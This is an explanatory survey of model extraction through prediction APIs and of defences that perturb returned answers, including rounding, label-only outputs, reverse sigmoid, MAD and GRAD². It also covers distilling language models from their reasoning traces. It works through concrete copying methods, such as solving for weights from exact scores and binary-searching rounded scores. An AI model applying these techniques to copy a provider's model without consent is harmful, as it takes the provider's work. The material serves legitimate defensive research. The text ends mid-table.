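# Can changing an API's answers stop a model from being copied without hurting its users?

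## How a model is copied through its API, and what a defence would have to achieve

Many companies sell access to a machine-learning model without handing over the model. The model runs on the provider's servers, and customers send requests and receive answers through an API (application programming interface), usually paying for each query. A customer may send a photograph and receive a list of likely labels, or send a question and receive a page of text. The model's internals stay private, but every answer is also an example of what the model does, and a customer who collects enough examples can train another model on them.

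Researchers call this model extraction, or model stealing. The provider's model is the target model, and the one the attacker trains is the copied model. Copying can take few queries. Wang, Yang and Ding (2025), in *Model Privacy*, cite a 2016 attack that copied a classifier of handwritten digits with 100 queries, for less than a dollar. They also rebuilt classifiers based on language models such as BERT and GPT, to similar accuracy, using 5% as many queries as there were examples in the original training set.

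Papers on language models use the terms "teacher" and "student" for the target and the copy. The terms come from distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. This is normal practice, and Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes it as widely used in the later training stages of the year's leading models. It becomes an attack when the teacher's provider has not agreed to it.

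Providers can limit accounts, look for suspicious patterns of use, hide watermarks in the model or go to court. With output perturbation, the provider instead changes each answer before returning it, so that it makes worse training material. The provider doesn't need to know who is asking. *ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) points out that methods for spotting attackers work only when the attackers' queries look different from other people's. But honest users, who only want the answers, may receive altered ones too.

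### The copying procedure

An attacker starts with unlabelled inputs, such as a large collection of photographs. Labelling them by hand would be expensive, but the target model labels them for the price of the queries. The attacker sends the inputs through the API and trains a model on the inputs and answers as if an expert had labelled them. Jagielski and Papernot (2020), in *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?': Ask 'Why?'*, note that every query costs money and adds to the risk of detection, so attackers borrow techniques that need few labels. With active learning, the attacker trains a rough copy early and then queries only the inputs on which that copy is least certain. With semi-supervised learning, the attacker queries a small part of the collection and also trains the copy on the unlabelled rest.

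Attackers can query the model with inputs from outside the provider's training data. Tang and colleagues test some attackers who draw 50,000 images from a public collection and others who generate synthetic images from 1,000 real ones.

An attacker copying a language model sends it prompts and collects the text it returns. The attacker then usually continues training an existing model on that text, a step called fine-tuning. Ding, Cui and colleagues, in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025), trained student models on public sets of about 17,000 and 114,000 examples. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, also lists less direct methods, including asking the target model to criticise and improve a draft solution, or to grade other models' answers and explain the grades.

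### Weights, behaviour or capability

The most ambitious aim is to recover the target's exact parameters, or weights, the numbers that training adjusts. This is impossible from inputs and outputs alone for the common type of network built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) explains why. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and its bias (a constant it adds) by a positive number c other than 1, and dividing its outgoing weights by c, changes the weights but leaves every answer the same. An outsider can therefore at best find one of many equivalent networks.

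Finding such a member, a copy that agrees with the target on every possible input, is sometimes feasible, and the same paper does it for two-layer networks. In the worst case it is infeasible. Jagielski and colleagues construct two-layer networks, 3k units wide, that take on the order of p^k queries to copy this way, where p is the number of values each input feature can take. Such a network can output zero on almost all inputs and something else on a tiny fraction of them, which the attacker has to find by chance. With 256 possible values per pixel and k = 10, the attacker needs about 10^24 queries.

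A looser aim is for the copy to behave like the target model on the inputs that matter. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the two models agree, mistakes included. It matters to someone planning a further attack, such as finding an input that fools the copy and then trying it on the original. Training on the target's answers can achieve only limited fidelity. Jagielski and Papernot report that two runs of the same training procedure on the same data produced different models, because of random starting values, random ordering and even small variations in the hardware.

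Most thieves would settle for a capable model of their own and have no reason to reproduce the target's errors. Their success is measured by extraction accuracy, the copied model's accuracy on the target's own test set. The term can be confusing in older papers. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) found that some use "extraction accuracy" for what others call fidelity, and *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) criticises the field for having no unified way of reporting an attack's success. A proof that nobody can recover the weights does not protect a defender against a competitor who only wants a capable model.

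Distilling a language model from its text belongs under this last aim. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, a legal commentary prompted by that year's large distillation campaigns, Sokhansanj (2026) stresses that the distiller does not break in and download weights or source code, so the target stays a black box. The copy keeps its own architecture, and its weights shift towards producing text similar to the target's. It may be much smaller than the target. According to the Frontier Model Forum, how good it becomes depends partly on how many outputs the attacker can get and how much computing power is available for training. The copy may also pick up the target's skills without its safety training.

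### Clean, returned and recovered answers

Three symbols, adapted from Tang and colleagues, are enough to describe any output perturbation. The target model computes a clean answer y. The provider applies a perturbation p and returns p(y). The attacker may then apply a recovery function r to estimate y, and train the copied model on r(p(y)).

Suppose a classifier with three classes computes the confidence scores y = (0.70, 0.20, 0.10), and the provider returns p(y) = (0.50, 0.15, 0.35). A naive attacker trains on the returned scores directly, so its recovery function r leaves them unchanged. An adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and looks for the original scores most likely to have produced the returned ones. If the provider used one fixed, reversible rule, this attacker could undo it completely. A defence therefore has to destroy information about y, or at least make it hard to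 recover.

For a language model, y is a piece of text, and p can either rewrite the finished text or change the odds by which the model picks each next token (a word or part of a word). Recovery then involves less arithmetic, and the attacker may instead throw out damaged answers, clean them up, or ask the same question again. Some defences also need to estimate which change would hurt the attacker's training most. The provider cannot see the attacker's model, so it uses a stand-in, called a proxy model.

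### Why scores and reasoning steps teach more than bare labels

A classifier can return a hard label, which is only the class with the highest score (the top-1 label), or a soft label, which is the full set of confidence scores. A model trained to copy the classifier learns more from soft labels. If a picture scores 0.70 for "dog", 0.25 for "wolf" and almost nothing for "lorry", the copy can also learn that dogs look like wolves, which it couldn't learn from the label "dog" alone.

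In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) compared hard labels (only the class) with soft labels (a score for each class) for training a speech recogniser with 85 million parameters. Trained on all the data with hard labels, the recogniser classified 58.9% of test frames (short slices of audio) correctly. With 3% of the data, it reached 44.5% using hard labels and 57.0% using soft labels from the fully trained model. An attacker who gets scores can therefore need far fewer queries than one who gets only labels.

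In language models, the reasoning trace, the intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer, plays a similar part. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, fine-tuned small models on a teacher model's solutions to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters solved 57.7% of the test problems after training on full traces, but only 5.2% after training on final answers alone. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 74.9% and 6.1% respectively. On the harder MATH problems, the Qwen model still did much better with full traces (44.2% against 10.4%), but the smallest Llama model learned little from either full traces or final answers and showed almost no gap.

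These gaps are probably near the upper end, since the final answer to a school problem is often a single number, which gives a student almost nothing to imitate. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) reports a smaller drop for a model that carries out tasks on websites, whose success rate fell from 41.5% to 33.6% when the researchers removed the teacher's reasoning from the training data. More detail does not always help. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) notes that a detailed derivation can come in a form the student struggles to learn. *Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary* cites conflicting results on whether distillation improves reasoning more than reinforcement learning (training by reward) does. How much a competitor gains from a frontier model's traces remains uncertain.

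### What honest users lose and what attackers pay

For classifiers, the simplest test of usefulness is whether the top-1 label stays the same. If it does, a customer who reads only the label loses nothing. Other customers use the scores themselves, for example to notice inputs unlike anything the model has seen, so Tang and colleagues also limit the L1 distortion, the sum of the absolute changes to the scores. In the example above, it is 0.20 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.50. Its maximum is 2, reached when all the probability moves to classes that had none.

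Text has no equally neat measure. The usual one is accuracy on a set of problems with known solutions. But a perturbed reasoning trace can end in the right number and still be confusing to read, so readability has to be assessed separately wherever customers see the trace. Customers may also have to retry. If a defence lowers the chance of a correct answer to 80% per attempt, and attempts are independent, a customer needs 1.25 attempts on average to get one.

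An attacker needs queries, distinct prompts, money and computation, and papers differ on which of these they count. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) counts only queries and distinct prompts. It does not count training, or filtering and cleaning the collected text, because the provider has no control over what happens on the attacker's machines. It counts prompts separately from queries because good prompts are hard to produce at scale, whereas resending an old prompt uses only another query. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) instead makes computation the attacker's main burden. The provider leaves the answers intact but requires the user to solve a computational puzzle first, and the puzzle gets harder the more the user's queries seem to reveal about the model.

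### The threat model: queries, prompts and interface

A claim that a defence works means little unless it specifies the attacker. Libon and colleagues describe the attacker with three parameters, (Q, D, P). The query budget Q is the total number of calls the attacker can make. The data budget D is the number of distinct prompts available. The interface profile P describes what the API lets a user send and see.

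Most evaluations of language-model defences set Q equal to D without stating it, so the attacker sends each prompt once and trains on whatever comes back. With Q larger than D, the attacker can repeat the prompts that produced wrong answers. With Q smaller than D, the attacker must choose which prompts to send. Libon and colleagues propose a fair value for Q called the matched-utility budget, which is D multiplied by the number of attempts an honest user would need per correct answer. With 5,000 prompts and the 1.25 attempts above, the attacker gets 6,250 queries. They use this budget to test a defence called antidistillation sampling, reasoning that a provider should assume attackers are at least as persistent as its customers.

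An API may let users set the randomness of the answers or "prefill" an answer, which forces the model to continue from an opening they supply. The provider may filter, shorten or summarise the text before returning it. The API may return only text, or also the probabilities of individual tokens. Providers change these features over time, and a defence that works with one set of features may fail with another.

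Work on classifiers often assumes a stronger attacker. The attacker in Tang and colleagues' paper can send unlimited queries, knows the target's architecture and can reproduce the perturbation for any clean answer. A defence that works against this attacker does not depend on secrecy, but the assumption may rule out schemes that would be good enough against an attacker with a limited budget.

### What "provably" could mean

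**A bound on recovery.** The claim is that no recovery function, however clever, can bring r(p(y)) close to y on average. Tang and colleagues prove a statement of this kind. For N answers with C scores each, collected as Y, the expected squared error satisfies

E‖r(p(Y)) − Y‖² ≥ (NC / 2πe) · exp(2h / NC),

where h is the conditional entropy of the clean answers given the returned ones, a measure of how uncertain someone who sees only the returned answers must remain. The more uncertainty the perturbation leaves, the larger the unavoidable error. The bound holds for every attacker who sees only the returned answers, whatever their computing power. But it concerns the training material and not the finished copy. An attacker who cannot reconstruct the scores may still have the correct labels, and labels can train a useful model.

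*Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022) shows that, under either of two standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn all ReLU networks above a certain fixed depth, even when it may query any point and receives exact answers. Such an algorithm would also break a problem that cryptographers believe to be intractable. If this result applied to commercial models, providers could return unaltered answers and honest users would lose nothing. However, the theorem only guarantees that some networks of this type are hard to learn, and these can be networks that encode a cryptographic function. It does not show that a classifier trained on photographs is one of them, and an efficient copying algorithm exists for networks with a single hidden layer.

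Hardness assumptions can also support defences that monitor queries. In *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*, Karchmer (2023) defines two properties a provider would want from such a defence. It is complete if honest users can use the model freely, and sound if it catches attackers and stops them from copying the model.

A defence can be judged by a proven ratio between the attacker's loss and the honest user's. Wang and colleagues define the privacy level PL_n as the expected error of the copied model after n queries, when the attacker uses the best strategy from a stated collection and the target is the hardest one in a stated class. They compare it with U_n, the average error that the defence may add to honest users' answers. A ratio PL_n/U_n of 1 means that the copy is as wrong as the answers customers receive. A ratio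 far above 1 would mean that a small harm to customers does great harm to copiers. This measure comes closest to what a provider needs to know, because it includes the customer's loss. However, the guarantee covers only attackers who use strategies in the stated collection, so a theorem about attackers who fit polynomials does not cover one who trains a neural network on the same answers.

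## Rounding the scores or returning only the label

The simplest way to perturb an API's answers is to round the confidence scores to a few decimals or return only the top-1 label. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) tested both defenses against their own attacks in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. At the time, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML all returned high-precision scores with each prediction, with BigML giving five decimals and Amazon 16 significant digits. The researchers trained a digit classifier in their own Amazon account, then copied it through the API with 650 queries, in 70 seconds and for seven cents. The copy agreed with the original on every input they tested.

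### Solving for the parameters

The attack is easiest to follow on a logistic regression, a simple model that sorts inputs into two classes. It multiplies each of its d inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a bias b, and so gets a number t = w·x + b. It then squeezes t into a score between 0 and 1:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Anyone can reverse this last step, because t = ln(s / (1 − s)). An attacker can therefore compute the exact value of w·x + b from the exact score for any input x they choose, which gives a linear equation in the unknown weights and bias. There are d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 queries are enough if none of the equations follows from the others. With fewer queries, many different models would fit the answers.

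An example logistic regression model has two inputs, weights (2, −1) and bias 0.5. The attacker sends (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the API returns full-precision scores, which are 0.622, 0.924 and 0.378 to three decimals. Inverting the logistic function gives t, the weighted sum of the inputs plus the bias, as 0.5, 2.5 and −0.5. Both inputs are zero in the first query, so the first value is the bias. Subtracting it from the other two gives the exact weights, 2 and −1.

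The number of queries needed to copy a model doesn't depend on how much data it was trained on. Tramèr and colleagues copied their two-class models with 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies' scores differed from the originals' by less than one part in a billion. With more classes the equations are no longer linear, but a standard training routine solves them. Small neural networks, with one hidden layer of 20 units, took 5,410 queries on average to copy with over 99.9% agreement with the originals.

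### What rounding changes

If the API rounds to one decimal, the three queries return 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4. The same arithmetic gives weights of about (1.79, −0.81) and a bias of 0.41. The copy resembles the original model but is inaccurate.

Rounding removes information from each answer, but an attacker can recover it with more queries because the rounding rule is fixed. The returned score changes from 0.5 to 0.6 exactly where the true score is 0.55, and there w·x + b must equal 0.2007. To find that point, the attacker holds the second input at 0, varies the first between −1 and 0, and keeps halving the interval in which the change occurs. Ten queries place it at −0.150, to within 0.001. A second search finds the change from 0.6 to 0.7 at a first input of 0.060, and a third finds the change from 0.5 to 0.6 along the other input, at 0.299. The attacker again has three exact equations. These thirty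 queries recover all three parameters to within 0.01, and ten more for each search cut the error about a thousandfold.

Tramèr and colleagues reran their equation-solving attack on rounded scores. For multiclass regressions, rounding to four or five decimals had no effect on the attack. Rounding to two or three decimals weakened it, but it still did far better than their best attack using only labels.

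Rounding worked better for decision trees, which pass an input through a series of tests until it reaches an endpoint, or leaf, with its own label and score. The attack told leaves apart by their scores, and rounding gave many leaves the same score. Rounding to three or four decimals severely weakened the attack on most of the trees, but for two trees that took rounding to two decimals.

### Returning only the label

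For a two-class model, returning only the label amounts to rounding the score at a single threshold, 0.5, so the same search still works. In the example, the label flips at −0.25 along the first input and at 0.5 along the second, and the line through those two points is the model's whole decision boundary. A copy with that boundary gives the same label as the model everywhere. The attacker can't recover the scale of the weights from labels alone, because weights of (4, −2) with a bias of 1 produce the same labels but more extreme scores.

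Tramèr and colleagues needed about 2,050 queries per model to search for the boundary this way, using a method from Lowd and Meek. That was 50 times as many as solving equations. Active learning took 827 queries on average to reach over 99% agreement. Multiclass regressions needed about 100 times as many queries as before, 26,000 on average and 65,000 at most. At Amazon's price of $0.0001 per prediction, 65,000 queries cost $6.50, so the increase was not much of an obstacle. For the small neural networks, 108,200 queries gave 99.2% agreement on test data, and the researchers doubted that a larger attack would be cheaper than paying for the API.

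### Why labels limit every score-based defence

If a defence distorts the scores but never changes which class comes first, an attacker can keep only the top class and have exactly the label that the undefended model would have given. In the notation used earlier, the recovery function r picks the largest entry of p(y) and is never wrong. A copy trained on those labels is as good as a copy of an API that returns only labels. Against an informed attacker, distorting the scores can therefore at most remove the advantage of scores over labels.

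How much scores help an attacker varies a great deal. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) found that they added little when the attacker's queries resembled the data the target was meant for, and helped mainly when the queries were very different and the attacker knew little beforehand. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) collected results from earlier attacks on classifiers of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. One attack that used unrelated images reached 77.3% fidelity with 10,000 scored answers and 64.2% with 10,000 labels. It needed 30,000 labels, about three times as many queries, to reach 78.4%. Another attack, which used only artificial images, made 20 million queries and reached an extraction accuracy of 91.3% from scores and 78.7% from labels.

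The argument assumes that the API reveals the model's top label for every query the attacker sends. It no longer holds if the provider changes labels, but then customers get wrong answers too. Changing only a few labels also does little to prevent copying. Oliynyk and colleagues tested two defences that altered about 1% of labels, and in most cases the copy's performance fell by no more than 1%. A provider might instead change labels only for queries that look suspicious, but it would have to tell the attacker's queries from a customer's. Rounding can also hide the top label by accident. Scores of 0.52 and 0.48 both become 0.5, so the attacker can't see which was higher unless the API returns the label separately.

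It also assumes that the attacker knows to discard the scores. An attacker who trains on badly distorted scores can end up with a worse copy than labels would have given. It further assumes that the attacker can make enough queries. An attacker with a fixed budget is worse off having to rely on labels, and a provider may be content with tripling the attacker's bill. Finally, it assumes that the attacker wants the label. Labels don't help someone who needs the target's own confidence scores, and a model that forecasts a price has no top class to return.

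### Label-only attacks on deep networks

Oliynyk and colleagues also measured how far labels alone can go. They trained 180 copies of each of three CIFAR-10 classifiers, varying the copy's architecture, the attacker's images, the number of queries and the way of choosing them. One target was a ResNet-34, a common image network, with 93.6% accuracy. Their copies of it used a smaller network that had already learned from ImageNet, a large public photo collection, and reached these extraction accuracies:

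| Attacker's images | 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 45,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target's own training images | 84.5% | 90.2% | 93.1% | 94.6% | 95.3% |
| Similar images from another collection | 71.6% | 83.0% | 85.9% | 88.2% | 89.7% |
| Images from a public image generator | 68.3% | 74.3% | 78.5% | 78.9% | 78.5% |

With the original images, the copy becomes more accurate than its target, presumably helped by its earlier training. With generated images, accuracy stops rising after 10,000 queries, so the quality of the images is what limits the attacker. Earlier label-only attacks with artificial images reached higher accuracy, up to 87.9%, but they took 8 million queries, while the target's training set had only 50,000 images.

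Several attacks try to get more information from each label. *Black-Box Dissector* (2021) erases the part of a picture that the label depends on, to reveal information that a single label does not show. *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (2022) trains a generator to produce query images, with a term that keeps them spread across the classes, and reports accuracy comparable to that of attacks using scores. A survey, *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), describes a later method that generates images near the decision boundary and reuses them so that it needs fewer queries.

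Attackers now work with few queries in specialised fields too. *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks* (2025) limits the attacker to 5,000 queries and top-1 labels. The attacker trains a first copy on the labelled images, uses it to help label more images without querying the target, and keeps only the high-confidence labels. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) uses the same query limit with generated images, and training the copy takes ten minutes on one graphics processor.

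### Exact parameters from labels alone

All of these attacks produce a model that behaves like the target. Other researchers, mostly cryptographers, try to recover a ReLU network's actual weights from labels, apart from differences that don't affect its answers. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) was the first to do this in experiments, but the computation required grew exponentially with the network's size. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) reduced that growth to polynomial.

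The method starts with the same halving search as the example above, in which the attacker takes two inputs with different labels and closes in on the boundary between them. In a ReLU network, this boundary is made of flat pieces and bends wherever a unit switches on or off. The attacker follows the boundary to a bend and measures the boundary's direction on either side. Measurements from many bends caused by the same unit reveal its weights, except for their overall sign. Once the attacker has worked out the signs, they know the first layer and repeat the procedure on the next.

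A unit that never switches between on and off leaves no bend. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, showed that a single unit that is almost always on can block the attack, and that catching it switching becomes exponentially harder with depth. They instead work out the missing weights from the next layer. According to *Normal Alignment* (2026), existing methods also guess the signs so weakly in deep layers that the total work can become exponential again.

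Two papers from the summer and autumn of 2026 made the attack much more practical. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, found a faster way to group bends by the unit that caused them. Grouping 2,000 bends took about a minute, compared with an estimated 847 hours before. They also recovered the convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small image classifier, in under 13 hours with about 2 billion queries. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, worked out the signs from bends already collected, with no extra queries. They could then carry out the whole attack on trained networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 units, using only labels. The copies gave the same label as the originals on 98.5% to 100% of inputs. However, those inputs were random noise,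 and the attack left out units that such noise almost never switches on but a real picture might.

Copying each four-layer network took about 5 billion queries, or some 390,000 for each of its roughly 13,500 parameters. Each six-layer network took about 100 billion. At Amazon's 2016 price, 5 billion queries would cost half a million dollars, for a digit classifier that costs almost nothing to train. The attacker must also know the architecture and be able to send any real-valued input, which an API that takes ordinary image files does not allow. For now, returning only labels protects the exact weights of commercial models fairly well, but it does much less to stop a competitor who would settle for similar accuracy.

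### What honest users lose

Rounding does customers little harm. In the example, the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 0) both fall in the positive class, with scores of 0.622 and 0.924. Rounded to 0.6 and 0.9, the scores are still easy to tell apart, and a customer who sends every case below 0.8 to a human reviewer would make the same decisions. With labels alone, the two cases look identical, so the customer must review everything or nothing and cannot trade false alarms against missed cases.

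Commercial services have withheld most of their models' scores. Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022), in *How to Steer Your Adversary*, reported that the OpenAI API returned the top 2% of its prediction values and AI21 Studio 0.03%. These figures are now out of date, and they count values without regard to their size. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the few largest often make up most of the total. A customer who wanted only the likeliest continuations therefore lost less information than the percentages suggest, but one who wanted the probability of a particular unlikely word could lose it altogether. Mazeika and colleagues add that withholding the values makes it harder for outsiders to examine the model. They proposed returning all the scores with small, deliberately chosen errors, so that customers keep most of the information and a copier who trains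 on the scores learns the wrong things.

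## Returning misleading confidence scores

Researchers have developed three main ways to distort the scores an API returns. The simplest applies a fixed formula. The other two estimate how each possible answer would change the attacker's model and pick the one that would harm it most.

### The reverse sigmoid

Lee, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations*, wanted to make the scores so misleading that an attacker would do better to ignore them and train on the top-1 labels. If y_j is the clean score of class j, the provider returns

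y′_j = α · ( y_j − β · [ s(γ · s⁻¹(y_j)) − 1/2 ] ).

Here s is the sigmoid function used in logistic regression, and s⁻¹ is its inverse. β sets the size of the distortion, γ sets its shape, and α rescales the results so that they sum to one. The term in square brackets is positive for scores above one half and negative for scores below it, so high scores fall and low scores rise.

Lee and colleagues arrived at this shape by assuming that the attacker's copy already matches the target, then asking which change to an answer would give the copy the largest training error. That change moves probability from the top class to the least likely ones, and the formula is a softened version of it.

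With β = 1 and γ = 0.2, clean scores of (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) become 0.658, 0.269 and 0.208 before rescaling, and the customer receives (0.58, 0.24, 0.18), an L1 distortion of 0.24.

The formula is hard to reverse because two different clean scores can give the same result. Clean scores of 0.10 and about 0.018, for example, both become 0.208 before rescaling. As a score shrinks towards zero, the amount added to it eventually grows faster than the score falls, so the result rises again. The same happens near one, where 0.90 and 0.982 both become 0.792. With two candidates for each of K classes, an attacker faces up to 2^K possible originals for a single answer, although many can be ruled out because clean scores must sum to one.

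To preserve utility, the defence was meant to keep the top-1 label the same. The attacker had unlabelled examples from the same collection as the target's training data and trained a copy on the returned scores. For each of six datasets (five of images and one of film reviews), Lee and colleagues searched for the mildest settings that cut the copy's performance by at least 20% after 19,200 queries. The "at least 20%" in their abstract is therefore partly a tuning target. On CIFAR-10, the defence reduced the copy's agreement with the target from 82% to 40%. Across the six datasets, the reduction ranged from 24 to 46 percentage points.

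The target's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell slightly, from 75% to 73%. But the protected classifier gave the same label as the unprotected one on only 85% of the test images, so the constraint did not hold strictly.

The figure of "up to 64 times more queries" in the abstract compares two attacks on an undefended digit classifier. An attacker with scores reached 97% agreement using 300 images, and one with only labels reached 96% using 19,200. The figure therefore measures only how many more queries an attacker needs without scores. On CIFAR-10 the ratio was only 4, and a label-only attacker still reached 78% agreement.

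Lee and colleagues measured the distortion as a KL divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two sets of probabilities. It was 1.26 nats (units based on natural logarithms) per query on CIFAR-10 and 3.27 on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Since e^1.26 is about 3.5, a CIFAR-10 customer received probabilities that were off by a factor of about 3.5 on a weighted average. For MNIST the factor was about 26.

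The reverse sigmoid needs no separate proxy model because it uses the target's own scores in place of the attacker's. Lee and colleagues did not isolate the effect of a mismatch between the two, but they attacked four CIFAR-10 targets with the same type of copy. The copy ended 37 points below the protected target when both had the same architecture, and 19, 13 and 1 points below for three other target architectures. They attribute the pattern to the targets' accuracy, since weaker targets give less confident answers, which the formula distorts less. But the first target was 75% accurate and the second 70%, which seems a small difference to halve the protection, so the mismatch may have mattered too.

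### Maximising angular deviation

Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Prediction Poisoning*, chose each distortion by its effect on the attacker's training. A neural network learns in small steps. After each example, the training procedure works out the direction in which to move the weights so that the network's scores come closer to the scores it was given. This direction is the negative gradient of the training loss. With the usual loss (cross-entropy), it has a simple form:

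update = y′_1 · g_1 + y′_2 · g_2 + … + y′_K · g_K = Gᵀy′.

Each g_k is the direction that would most increase the logarithm of the copy's score for class k, and G is the matrix whose rows are these directions. The returned scores are therefore the weights in a mixture of the K directions, so the provider controls the mixture.

Orekondy and colleagues choose y′ so that the attacker's update points as far as possible from the update that the clean scores would have caused. They maximise

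‖ Gᵀy′ / ‖Gᵀy′‖ − Gᵀy / ‖Gᵀy‖ ‖² = 2 · (1 − cos θ),

where θ is the angle between the two updates. They call the method MAD, for maximising angular deviation. The returned scores must be non-negative and sum to one, and their L1 distance from the clean scores must not exceed a budget ε. In a variant called MAD-argmax, the top-1 label must also stay the same.

Since G depends on the attacker's weights, the provider computes it on a proxy model and hopes that a bad direction for the proxy is also bad for the attacker. The problem still has no simple exact solution, so the provider first tries each answer that gives one class a score of 1 and keeps the one with the largest angle. It then moves from the clean scores towards that answer until it has used up the budget.

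For example, suppose the proxy has only three adjustable numbers, one bias for each of three classes, all still at zero. It gives every class a score of 1/3, and its update is the returned scores minus 1/3 each. The clean scores (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) give an update of (0.37, −0.13, −0.23), which raises class 1 and lowers the other two. Returning (1, 0, 0) instead would turn the update by 9 degrees, (0, 1, 0) by 111 degrees, and (0, 0, 1) by 129 degrees. The provider therefore shifts the scores it returns towards class 3.

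Moving the scores all the way from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0, 0, 1) would be an L1 distortion of 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.8. With a budget of 0.5, the provider can move them 28% of the way and return (0.51, 0.14, 0.35). The attacker's update becomes (0.17, −0.19, 0.02), which is 44 degrees away from the correct direction, and the copy learns to raise class 3 slightly when it should lower it. The customer still sees class 1 ranked first. With a budget above about 0.68, however, class 3 would overtake class 1 and the customer would get the wrong label. MAD-argmax prevents this by moving the scores no further than a tie, (0.50, 0, 0.50).

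This tiny proxy always favours the least likely class, but in a real network the directions g_k change with every image, and that information matters. When Orekondy and colleagues replaced G with a matrix that ignored the network, the defence became much weaker, and moving the scores towards a random class worked even less well.

MAD was tested on six image classifiers against four attacks, each using 50,000 queries. Three of the attacks started from at most 1,000 images and altered them to make new queries. The fourth, Knockoff Nets, sent ordinary photographs from an unrelated collection and was the strongest. On MNIST, MAD cut the Knockoff copy's accuracy from 99.1% to 69.8%, while the target lost less than one point. On CUB200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, the copy fell from 65.1% to 41.9% and the target lost two points. The MNIST target misread only 0.6% of digits before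 the defense, so losing even half a point would nearly double its mistakes.

These gains depend on the attacker using the scores. Against both MAD-argmax and the reverse sigmoid, an attacker who kept only the top label recovered up to 100% of the copy's original performance. Without the label constraint, MAD still reduced the performance of such an attacker's copy by nine points on CIFAR-10, because some of the returned labels were wrong.

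Orekondy and colleagues also tested the defence when the attacker's model differed from the proxy. With a VGG-16 proxy, the defence held up against copies built on three other architectures. Differences in weights mattered more. In one test, the provider knew the attacker's exact weights and could use the maximum distortion of 2. The defence turned the CIFAR-10 copy's updates by 114.7 degrees on average, which is more than a right angle and so pushed the copy backwards. With a proxy, the average was 76.5 degrees, so the updates still pointed partly in the right direction, although this test also used a different training set-up.

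Their best proxy was an untrained network with random weights. They conjectured that a network with a high training loss gives stronger signals about which way to change the confidence scores.

### Gradient redirection

Mazeika and colleagues reached a different conclusion about proxies and found a much faster way to compute the distortion. Instead of maximising the angle, they choose a direction z in the space of the copy's weights and push the attacker's update along it as far as the budget allows. To do this, the provider maximises the inner product ⟨Gᵀy′, z⟩. As in MAD, the scores must sum to one, none can be negative and the L1 distortion can be at most ε.

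The new objective is linear in the returned scores. Each class k has a fixed value c_k = g_k · z, the amount by which a unit of probability on that class pushes the copy along z, and the total push is the sum of y′_k · c_k. The provider can therefore maximize the push by adding ε/2 of probability to the class with the highest value and taking a total of ε/2 from the classes with the lowest values, starting with the lowest.

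Suppose the clean scores are (0.70, 0.20, 0.10), the three values are 0.1, −0.4 and 0.3, and ε is 0.5. The provider moves 0.25 to class 3, which has the highest value. It takes 0.20 from class 2, which has the lowest value, and the remaining 0.05 from class 1. The customer receives (0.65, 0, 0.35). Mazeika and colleagues prove that this procedure always finds the best possible answer. The proof covers a single training step on a network whose weights the provider knows, so it guarantees nothing about the attacker's finished copy.

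MAD is slow because it needs the whole matrix G, which takes one backward pass (the computation that produces a gradient) through the proxy for every class. For a language model that scores tens of thousands of tokens, that would mean tens of thousands of passes per query. Gradient redirection needs only the K values c_k, and the provider can get all of them at once by computing one gradient and then differentiating through that computation (double backpropagation). The extra work is roughly that of three ordinary predictions, however many classes there are. On the same graphics processor, MAD took 0.15 seconds per CIFAR-10 query and 2.66 seconds per CUB200 query, while gradient redirection took 0.04 and 0.42 seconds.

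The full defence, called GRAD², sets z to a vector of ones for every query. This pushes all the copy's weights upwards, which is useless to the attacker. In tests, the constant direction worked better than pushing each update away from its own clean direction, where the pushes from different images can cancel out.

The attack was again Knockoff Nets, in two versions. In one, the queries were photographs chosen to match the target's classes, and in the other they were unrelated photographs. The first version is more dangerous, so the table gives the error rate of the copy it produced, measured on the target's test set. A higher error rate means better protection.

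| Target's images | No defence | GRAD², L1 0.1 | GRAD², L1 0.2 | GRAD², L1 0.5 | MAD, L1 0.5 | Reverse sigmoid, L1 0.5 |
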